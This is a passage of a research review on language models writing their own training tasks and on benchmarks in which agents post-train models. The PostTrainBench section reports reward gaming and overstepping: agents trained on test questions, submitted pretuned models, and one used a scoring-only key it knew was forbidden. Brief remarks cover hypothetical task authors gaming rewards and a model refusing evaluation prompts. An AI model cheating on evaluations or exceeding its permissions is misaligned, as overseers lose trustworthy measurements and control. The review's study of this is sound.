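When the 8B model instead imitated a 70B model's attempts at self-written tasks, its success rate reached 32.2%, a gain almost twice as large as the one from practising alone. The experiment had only one round, and the model that wrote the tasks stayed fixed.

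### Self-written software bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the strongest comparison with human-made tasks in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They started with a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They gave it real codebases in containers, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

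In one role, the model works out how to run the tests, damages the code and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. Software then checks that the original code passes the tests, the damaged code fails them, and every changed file contributes to the failure. In its other role, the model sees the removed tests and tries to repair the code. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new repair task.

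An invalid bug earns a reward of −1, and a valid bug that the model repairs in all or none of its attempts earns −0.8. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts per bug, the best strategy is to write bugs that the model repairs about 20% of the time. Harder bugs would earn more if at least one attempt succeeded, but all eight would fail too often.

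After 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. A copy trained with the same codebases and settings, but on bug reports and tests that people had made or selected, did worse on both benchmarks throughout training. This is good evidence that M can exceed 1 without a stronger author, although measurement noise on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points. The self-written tasks still relied on a lot of human work, since people had written the codebases and supplied most of the knowledge in their tests.

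How much the training helped depended on the kind of bug. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to change single lines, and training on these helped least. Prompts that told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes produced more useful bugs. People wrote those prompts, so they supplied some of the skill in choosing useful tasks.

### R-Zero and agreement in place of a checker

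In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the outside checker. Two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and Solver, which answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

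Three rounds of training on self-written questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to between 49 and 50 (the paper's own figures differ slightly). Training on human-labelled problems instead gave 50.6 (recalculated from the published scores), so M was about 0.9. Training on the self-written questions first and then on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labelled problems alone.

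A fourth round undid some of the gain. The table also shows a version in which one model played both roles. Gemini judged whether the majority answers were right.

| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
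| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. In terms of the earlier model of repeated rounds, r was far below 1 from the start and then became negative.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after its first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the model with 4 billion was still improving when only about half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on material it wrote itself may also reduce variety or amplify the model's existing biases.

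### J-Zero and ten rounds of improvement

The longest sustained improvement without a program to check answers comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*. They added a Judge, a separate model that scores the Solver's answers, and trained it further in every round. To avoid having the Judge learn from its own scores, they used pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made:

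- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer questions.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. In the first round, it preferred the Solver's answer in 88% of comparisons but the assembled answer in only 21%. In later rounds, it preferred the Solver's answer in about 66% and the assembled answer in 70–80%. The Judge therefore trained on many wrong comparisons early on, when the Solver could not yet handle the subtasks reliably.

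Qwen3-4B-Base improved in each of ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on tests with definite answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds. When the Judge was frozen instead of trained, the model improved as quickly for three rounds, then levelled off with gains of 7.8 and 6.8 points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on training the Judge, but continued improvement after the third round did.

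However, some of J-Zero's advantage over R-Zero may have come from the earlier training of its Judge, an existing 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to rate answers. R-Zero had no such help. Chu and colleagues also did not test any Solver above 8 billion parameters or any model already trained to reason at length.

A "round" can be a small amount of training, so the number of rounds alone is a poor way to compare these systems.

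| System | What decides if an answer is right | How long the gains lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | Over 200 steps for the 7B and 14B models, but the 3B model levelled off |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The codebase's tests | All 150 steps |
| R-Zero, 4B | Agreement among the Solver's answers | 45 Solver steps, or three rounds, then a decline |
| J-Zero, 4B | A Judge that keeps training | All 150 Solver steps, or ten rounds |

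Running programs gives more dependable training than voting, but an outside checker is not sufficient by itself.

### Why the gains stop

Python can confirm that a puzzle has a definite answer, but not that the puzzle is worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes plateaus in self-play to rewarding the task-writing model only for the solver's pass rate. The model learns to write artificially complicated problems that have the right pass rate but teach little. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe the same problem in models that write theorems for a prover, even though a computer can check the proofs with certainty. They prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the theorems are connected well enough, and propose steering the model towards writing more varied theorems.

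Generated questions can also look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that penalizing similar questions within one batch does not stop a model from repeating questions from earlier rounds. Questions with different wording can also require the same reasoning. R-Zero's penalty has both weaknesses because it compares only the wording of questions within a single batch.

Wei and colleagues explain how a more capable task author could make training less useful. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, so that the bug appears to have the ideal difficulty even though the solver could never get better at fixing it. Requiring the test to give the same result each time wouldn't solve the problem, because the author could make the result depend unpredictably on the exact text of the repair. The author could also keep setting longer multiplications, each hard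 enough to earn it a reward, and the solver would learn nothing else.

These strategies are theoretical, and the researchers don't report seeing them. They still recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and limiting how far the task-writing model departs from its original instructions. A model that becomes better at earning its own reward may become a worse teacher, which counts against a simple runaway loop.

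More recent systems bring back outside material. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes two of them. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) bases new tasks on skills found in the agent's earlier attempts and favors tasks likely to improve its results on a trusted set of problems. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) mixes in reference examples to keep the bugs close to realistic ones. *SWE-growth* itself adds a teacher model to help choose tasks that the teacher can solve more reliably than the student. Outside coding, *Dr. Zero* (2026) has a model write its own research questions but relies on a search engine for information.

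### New ability or more reliable ability

Training might enable a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it might make the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

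1 − (1 − p)^k.

In this invented example, training makes a model much better at one problem but unable to solve another:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 31% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who measured only pass@1 would conclude that the model had become four times as capable. With 256 attempts, the untrained model does better.

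*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews work supporting the view that self-improvement mostly makes models more reliable. Some researchers describe it as "sharpening", in which a model becomes more likely to give answers it already favored. In another line of research, pass@1 rose while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell. The paper argues that once a model has learned all it can from its tasks, further training resembles distilling the model into itself.

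In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, pass@4 rose from 27.9% to 41.3%, which seems to favor the other side, but the invented example shows that pass@4 can rise even when a model loses an ability. Their trained model also solved fewer tasks in one attempt (23.5%) than the original did in four (27.9%). Only in web browsing did the trained model solve more in one attempt (44.9%) than the original did in four (42.1%). That is a large improvement, but showing that the original model could not do those tasks at all would take many more attempts.

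Absolute Zero's results fit the reliability explanation fairly well. The Qwen2.5-7B model that trained on its own puzzles averaged 46.8, while the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions averaged 46.7. Training on its own puzzles may therefore have brought out much the same ability as ordinary training would. The model also improved greatly in mathematics without training on any mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that it already had some of the knowledge.

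Wei and colleagues make the best case that a model can gain new abilities by writing its own training tasks. They argue that someone with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have put into real codebases. A model that writes its tasks from those codebases could therefore learn things that neither it nor the interpreter contained. However, they gave the model only one attempt per benchmark problem, so their results cannot confirm this.

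*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses a different measure, counting how many problems from a fixed hard set the model solves during a long run. Some of the new solutions might come from luck, so the count would be more informative alongside the number the untrained model solves in the same total number of attempts.

Greater reliability could matter a lot even if training adds no new ability. In a job with 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%. But gains in reliability will eventually stop, so they alone cannot sustain runaway improvement.

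### Whether the model becomes a better author

R-Zero has the clearest evidence that training can make a model better at writing training tasks, which a runaway loop of self-improvement would require. A 4B Solver averaged 49.9 when trained on questions from a trained Challenger and 45.0 when the Challenger was untrained. An 8B Solver averaged 53.7 with the trained Challenger and 52.1 with the untrained one.

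The Challenger's later questions were harder, but not clearly better. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, a Solver saved after the first round got 59% of first-round questions right and 47% of third-round ones. The labels also became less accurate over these rounds. Using one model as both Challenger and Solver produced worse labels than using two, so learning to solve problems did not automatically make a model better at setting them.

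Training the model to write tasks made less difference in the other experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained their model only to solve puzzles, and not to write them, its average was 1.4 points lower (45.4 instead of 46.8). Wei and colleagues found almost no advantage in rewarding bugs according to how often the model repaired them, compared with rewarding any valid bug. They suspect that a single noisy pass rate contains too little information about what made a bug useful. J-Zero's Judge did improve on a separate test of grading, however, so at least one part of the training signal can get better within such a loop.

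Another system, SEAL, learns to write its own study material. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article about self-improvement research, describes how the model reads new information and writes notes for training itself. Software trains the model on the notes, tests it and rewards the notes that led to better results. After two rounds, accuracy on questions about the new information had risen from 32.7% to 47.0%, and the 7B model's notes worked better than GPT-4.1's. Training on any notes would probably have produced some of that rise. The method also takes a lot of computation, because judging each set of notes requires another training run, and repeated training can make the model forget what it learned earlier.

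A model can thus get better at writing training tasks when researchers train it directly to do so. These experiments do not show that a generally stronger successor will write better tasks, or that such an improvement will continue over generations. Swapping the task authors from successive rounds would help to settle this. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wen and others, similarly concludes that systems across the wider field have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

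### Who wrote, checked and chose

| Job | Absolute Zero | Self-Challenging Agents | Self-play SWE-RL | R-Zero and J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill to train | People chose code reasoning and three kinds of puzzle | People chose the tools and settings | People chose bug repair | People chose mathematics for R-Zero and a broader mix for J-Zero |
| Building tasks and environments | The model wrote the puzzles | The model wrote tasks in environments that people built | The model damaged code that people wrote | The Challenger wrote the questions |
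| Writing the grader or reward | Python produced the answers | The model wrote the checks | The model chose from tests that people wrote | The Solver's votes in R-Zero, and the Judge in J-Zero |
| Checking quality | Software, using fixed rules | Software, using the model's examples | Software, using fixed rules | Software, using agreement or the spread of scores |
| Running training and deciding what to scale up | People | People | People | People |

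The models did most of the task writing with far less ability than a researcher needs, and some had only 4 billion parameters. People supplied the reward formulas for the task-writing models and the rules for rejecting bad tasks, and they decided when to stop training. The choice of when to stop affected R-Zero's result, because a fourth round would have lowered the 4B model's score by about 2.6 points.

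## Tests that hand agents the whole training job

In the experiments described so far, people designed the training procedure and a language model took over one or two of the five jobs. Several benchmarks from 2026 give an agent a model to improve, a computer and a deadline, and leave the training to the agent. These benchmarks give some idea of how much harder the whole job is than writing tasks and graders, although the agents write few of either.

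### PostTrainBench

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions or answer in the requested form. *Post-training* then turns the base model into a usable assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training on their own.

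In each run, the agent receives one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful data-center GPU. It gets no starter code or training data. It can use any method, but it must not train on the test questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model. People choose the skill and how to measure success, and the agent does all the other work.

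The overall score is a weighted average. A benchmark counts for more if there is a smaller gap between the base models and the *official models*, the versions that the makers tuned themselves. With these weights, an agent's position between the two overall scores equals the average, over the seven benchmarks, of

(agent's score − base score) / (official score − base score),

which is the share of each gap that the agent closed. The best agent in the March 2026 paper ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. It therefore closed 15.7/43.6, or 36%, of the gap. The last column below applies the same formula to each benchmark.

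| Target | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
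| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The third column gives the scores of untrained base models given a few worked examples in the prompt. Except on function calling, the agent's trained models beat these scores by at most 3 points, and on programming they scored 7 points lower. On the science questions, the agent closed 61% of the gap, but its model still scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the training apparently only taught the models to answer in the right form. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% overall by fixing this kind of problem, and that going much further will require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

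Agents did best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own tuned version scores 67%. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version, which its makers had trained to use tools. In every question on the function-calling test, the model reads a request and a description of a function, and must write one exact call. Public datasets of such calls exist, and an agent can quickly check whether training is helping. Google also had to make its model good at conversation, reasoning and many languages, whereas the agent could spend all ten hours on one skill, with no penalty if the model got worse at others.

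The overall gap between 23.2% and 51.1% is also a poor measure of skill, because official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours. A fairer comparison would give human experts the same ten hours.

Some of the difficulty is in managing the work. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at programming. It began training on 203,178 examples, and the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then found that a missing configuration file was preventing the trained model from loading. The model's score rose from zero to 28.7%, and a last round on up to 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The whole run cost $4.62 in model fees. None of the steps required a new idea, but the oversized first job took up more than half the agent's time.

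The agents also wrote very little training signal. They all relied mainly on *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and mostly took the examples from existing datasets. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised training and with a reward that only checked the final answer. PostTrainBench therefore measures how well agents choose data and run training, but provides little evidence of how well they could write graders or environments.

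### Invalid runs and corrected scores

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. A judging model that read the code and data from each run flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Most of the flagged agents had trained their models on test questions, whether directly, in lightly disguised copies, or through other datasets that contained them. Others wrote training examples to match specific questions their model had failed. One agent gave up on training and submitted a version that the model's makers had already tuned. In an earlier set of runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training examples with an access key meant only for scoring, several hours after noting in its reasoning that this was forbidden.

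Some violations may have been accidental. The function-calling benchmark's test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used them for three of the four base models without recognizing what they were. The same agent set the 89% record, presumably in a run that the judge accepted.

Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the base model's score. This removes the reward for cheating, but it also treats an agent that broke the rules as if it had no skill. Opus 4.6 might have improved on the base model without cheating in some of its 12 flagged runs, so its average may be too low. Violations that the judge missed would make the average too high. If agents trained their own successors, such cheating would be another reason to keep the scoring out of their control.

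### Agents that build a reinforcement learning loop

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test the part of the job that agents can avoid in PostTrainBench. Its six tasks are divided into three levels, each of which adds a requirement. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model on fixed problems scored by rules. At the highest, it has to build a complete reinforcement learning loop that collects new attempts from the trainee after each update.

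The biggest success came on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. An agent raised the trainee's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by training it first to imitate examples and then with GRPO on new attempts at the game. ALFWorld already defines when a chore is finished, so the agent had to get the training loop working but did not have to invent a measure of success. On DeepSearchQA, which tests online research, the gain was only 2.75 points, within measurement noise.

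These results depended heavily on which language model ran the agent. With the agent software unchanged, switching models changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. Building a working training loop evidently takes skill that some otherwise capable models lack.

Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on fresh attempts gave the best final result only on ALFWorld, while supervised methods did better on the other benchmarks. This may be because of the fixed budget rather than because the agents were bad at reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh attempts takes a lot of computation, so a human expert with the same budget might also choose to train on existing examples.

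### AutoTrainess and instructions from people

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures based on how experienced engineers train models. The procedures cover data preparation, training, evaluation, and planning with a log of past experiments. For example, the agent must do a small trial run before a large one and always use the same training software. After each evaluation, it must read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether the failures come from the data, the training or the format of the prompt.

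On PostTrainBench, these procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21 to 26.94. They helped a weaker agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more, raising its score from 12.13 to 19.58. So some of what agents lack is ordinary know-how that people can write down.

Yu and colleagues also removed one set of procedures at a time, using GPT-5.4 to train Qwen3-4B.

| Procedures given to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
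| None | 26.7 |
| All four sets | 32.6 |
| All except data preparation | 29.1 |
| All except training | 20.2 |
| All except evaluation | 24.0 |
| All except planning and logging | 24.1 |

Removing the advice on data lowered the score by 3.5 points, compared with 12.4 for the advice on training and about 8.5 for either of the other two kinds. This would make sense if GPT-5.4 could already prepare training material fairly well but needed more help with running and directing the work.

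However, the experiment measures how useful the advice was, and the advice on data may have been worse. The agent did worse when only the training procedures were removed than when all four sets were, so the sets depend on one another. The results cover only one trainee, and repeated runs of PostTrainBench can differ by about 2 points even when averaged over four trainees. "Data preparation" mostly meant finding and cleaning existing data. With all the procedures in place, the agent read the contents of datasets 725 times but generated new data only 22 times.

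Even with this help, the agent progressed largely by trial and error. It trained and evaluated a model 111 times and kept only 7 improvements. Without planning and logging, it made 30 attempts and kept 2. A record of earlier attempts made a large difference, as it did in the searches for robot rewards, but each attempt here took much longer to test.

### RSI-Dojo and agents trained to train models

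Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained agents to post-train language models. Each practice task needed a base model to improve and a benchmark to score it. To create these tasks, their software collected papers from seven major AI conferences and tasks from an existing evaluation platform. Agents then picked out those with usable data, installed the scoring code and checked that it ran. Of 547 candidates, 281 passed the filters. One filter required GPT-5-mini to score at least 10 points higher than a small base model. Agents built most of this training environment for AI research, but researchers had already created the datasets and the measures of success.

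Stronger models attempted these tasks, and Gao and colleagues kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and ended with a better model. They then trained two Qwen models to imitate these sessions. On PostTrainBench, the 9-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 7.72 to 16.46, and the 35-billion-parameter agent's rose from 13.08 to 29.95. Before the imitation training, the larger agent completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations of base model and benchmark, and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26.

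The larger agent's score depended heavily on which sessions it was trained on. On PostTrainBench Lite, a shorter version of the test, it scored 53.3 when the sessions had passed both filters, 30.7 when the researchers checked only for mistakes, and 26.1 when they checked only whether the session had produced a better model. A session can succeed despite bad habits, and an agent trained on it learns those habits.

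Although this training is distillation, the larger agent may have overtaken its teachers on this benchmark. It scored 29.95 against 29.52 for GLM-5.2, which Gao and colleagues describe as stronger than those teachers, but the margin is tiny. The researchers also say that they have not closed the self-improvement loop. Their agents trained smaller models, and nobody used the agents to train their own successors.

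Newer models have beaten the March score. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reported 27.9% for the best agent. Gao and colleagues collected or measured the following results. The share of the gap closed is calculated with the formula above.

| Agent | Score | Gap closed | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% | Original version |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 45% | Version 1.1 |
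| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 48% | Version 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 56% | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% | Version 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 50% | AutoTrainess procedures |
| RSI-Dojo, 35 billion parameters | 30.0 | 51% | AutoTrainess procedures |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 66% | AutoTrainess procedures |

Version 1.1, released in July 2026, made cheating harder. The agents in the last three rows had human-written procedures and datasets that were already downloaded, but a less powerful GPU. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also trained models on the output of a larger model in 10 of its 28 runs. The rules allow this, but it is a fairly simple way to raise a score, and an agent trying to improve on the strongest existing model could not use it.

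The table leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, and some of them are hard for outsiders to test. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Comparing the two skills

The important comparison for the inability argument is between a model's skill at writing training signal and its skill at directing research. None of these four projects scores the two skills separately. The AutoTrainess experiment comes closest, by removing advice on one part of the work at a time.

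OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of several research skills. Besides PostTrainBench Lite, they include writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up a small pretraining run and finding bugs in 41 of the company's past experiments. Astra scored 78% on finding the bugs, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In six of the 41 tasks, Astra must rediscover misbehavior or faulty environments without being told what to look for, which is close to checking quality. But none of these tests has Astra write tasks and graders and then measures how much another model learns from them.

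Gao and colleagues mention two benchmarks that isolate the work on data. In CurationBench, agents find and filter datasets. In RSIBench-Data, they revise the training data for a fixed model after seeing its results. Testing the same agents on one of these and on a benchmark for directing research would help, but it would still require comparing scores on different scales.

Such comparisons can be badly misleading. Agent World Model's AI-written environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the BFCLv3 function-calling benchmark by 12.1 points. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 did the whole training job and raised the average score on one part of the same benchmark by 74.4 points. The larger gain doesn't show that the whole job is easier than one part of it, because the 8-billion-parameter model could already call functions fairly well, while the PostTrainBench trainees were base models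 that almost never produced a valid answer. The budgets also differed, as did the human baselines, which range from a single robot reward to a company's full post-training effort.

A direct test would use the same trainee, compute and hidden final exam for both skills:

1. In the writing test, people choose a skill and fix the training procedure. The model writes the tasks and graders, and software trains the trainee on them.
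2. In the directing test, people supply a large bank of checked tasks and graders. The model chooses which skills to train, runs small experiments, interprets the results and decides how to spend the remaining compute.

Human experts would take both tests with the same number of hours and the same compute. The score in each would be the model's gain divided by the experts' gain. Here is an invented result for a trainee that starts at 40%:

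| Test | Trainee after experts' work | Trainee after model's work | Model's share of the experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 49% | 90% |
| Directing | 48% | 42% | 25% |

A result like this would count strongly against the inability argument, because it would show that a model that is poor at directing research can write training signal nearly as useful as an expert's. The test would also need models of different strengths. If their scores for writing and directing rose together, failure at directing would be good evidence of weakness at writing, which would support the argument.

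Each result would have to be an average over several runs. If identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four runs would have a standard error of 1 point. That would be enough to distinguish the two directing gains in the example (2 and 8 points), but not the two writing gains (9 and 10). Counting invalid runs as zero gain would confuse dishonesty with inability, so the researchers should report those runs separately.

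At the scale of PostTrainBench, this would cost less than $1,500, plus model fees and the experts' time. Five models and one team of experts would each do both tests four times, making 48 runs of ten hours at the $2.50 to $3 per GPU hour that Rank and colleagues assume. But the price is low because the task is small. Improving a small model for ten hours involves far fewer choices than a research program that lasts months, so a model could do well on this directing test and still be unable to run such a program.

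## What AI companies report from their own training

Most of the experiments so far trained robot controllers or fairly small language models. AI companies publish less about their methods, but they train much larger models that people use for real work. Some of these companies now use one model to prepare training environments for the next.

### Cursor's autoinstall

Cursor makes a tool in which AI agents write and edit code, and trains its own Composer models for it. SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

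Before training a model on a codebase, a developer has to get the code running. A freshly downloaded project usually lacks the libraries, settings and services it depends on, so a model would spend much of its attempt installing software instead of solving the task. If the set-up is bad enough, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. In *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, Jain, Warner and Zhai describe how Cursor used an earlier model, Composer 1.5, to prepare environments for training its successor, Composer 2.

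To set the goal, one agent reads the project's instructions, tries some common tools, and proposes ten commands that should work once the environment is set up, with a general description of what they should print. The commands might install the project, run its tests or start the program. A second agent receives the unconfigured code and three of the commands, and tries to get them working. The system runs all three and compares the output with the description. If anything is wrong, the second agent starts again, and after five failures the system discards the environment.

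The set-up agent often has to create stand-ins for missing parts, such as placeholder images, fake database tables, or an imitation of an online storage service. In one experiment, Cursor tried the system on Celo, a large blockchain project with sparse instructions. The goal-setting agent searched the project's website for more commands and included a small sample application among its targets. The set-up agent found that it also needed Foundry, a separate project, and read its documentation online. The first attempt failed because the sample application did not start. On the second attempt, the agent created a fake user, and the application ran.

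This work takes persistence and familiarity with software tools, but few decisions about research. Retries also make up for a lack of skill. If each try had an independent 30% chance of success, five tries would succeed on 83% of codebases (1 − 0.7⁵). The tries are not independent, though, because an agent that fails on a project once will probably fail on it again. The discard rule therefore favors projects that are easy to install, which may not be the most useful for training.

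Using separate agents prevents the set-up agent from choosing easy commands for itself, but both agents can still misunderstand the project in the same way. For example, a fake login may be enough to start a program but useless for a later task about login security. Autoinstall also only sets up the project, so the bug or missing feature that the trainee works on, and the grader for it, have to come from elsewhere.

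### What the Composer scores measure

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, and Composer 1.5 scored 47.9%. It would be wrong to credit autoinstall with the 13.8 points, because Cursor changed much else. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives these results, all measured with Cursor's own software:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
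|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that already did about as well as Composer 1.5 on the two public benchmarks. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

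The extra pretraining probably accounts for part of the gain. In a side experiment, Cursor gave versions of a smaller Qwen model three amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining later earned higher rewards. Cursor also rewarded Composer 2 for coding style and clear communication, and penalized it for taking too long on easy requests.

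To measure what autoinstall added, Cursor would need to train a second copy of Composer 2 with the same pretraining and reinforcement learning, but in environments that engineers had set up without the older model's help. The ratio of the two models' gains would be the capability multiplier M. The Qwen experiment had this kind of design, so a small version for autoinstall should be feasible.

Jain and colleagues also expect Composer 2 to be better at autoinstall than its predecessor, since Terminal-Bench includes tasks about setting up software. That improvement would be the second step of a loop. An easy check would be to run both models on the same codebases and count how many working environments each produces. A full swap test would also train identical models on the two sets of environments.

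The *Composer 2 Technical Report* offers evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. During training, Composer 2's average score rose, and so did its best score out of several attempts. Cursor concludes that the model learned to reach more correct solutions rather than only repeating its usual ones. However, as with the pass@4 results of Zhou and colleagues, the best of a few attempts can improve without any new ability, so the conclusion depends on how many attempts Cursor allowed.

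### Harder tasks for later Composer models

Composer 2.5 started from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2 but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones.

One method was feature deletion, in which an agent received a codebase with many tests and removed a feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model being trained then had to rebuild the feature, and was graded on the tests that failed after the deletion. As with planted bugs, the agent doesn't need to be able to do the task it sets, although deleting a feature cleanly takes some care.

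Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 share a starting point, so comparing them is more informative than comparing Composer 2 with Composer 1.5. But Cursor also introduced a new training method, in which the model gets a hint at the point where it made a mistake and learns to act as it would have with the hint, so the effect of the extra tasks again can't be separated from that of other changes. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Cursor did not disclose which model generated the tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from using a stronger model to write them.

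Agents built whole training environments for Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained with SpaceX's AI division. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then build, test and refine the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. It describes this use of agents as one way the previous model sped up work on the next.

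If that estimate is even roughly right, the agents saved an enormous amount of human labor, but the labor saved doesn't measure how much they improved the model. Without them, Cursor would probably have built fewer or simpler environments, and nobody has published how much worse that would have made Grok 4.5.

In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a conference talk about training at Cursor, Robinson (2026) says people are still needed to design very hard problems. This takes "some amount of research or taste" and enough compute to try many ideas at once, since some will fail. Robinson expects the people who train the models to become the bottleneck once compute is plentiful.

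### DeepSeek's synthetic environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | AI-written |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | From existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | From existing sources |
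| General use of tools | 4,417 | AI-written | AI-written |

Models wrote the instructions for 64% of the tasks, but wrote both the instructions and the environment for only 5%. But even for software repair, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 installed the programs and got their tests running. An automated check kept a task only if the known repair made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

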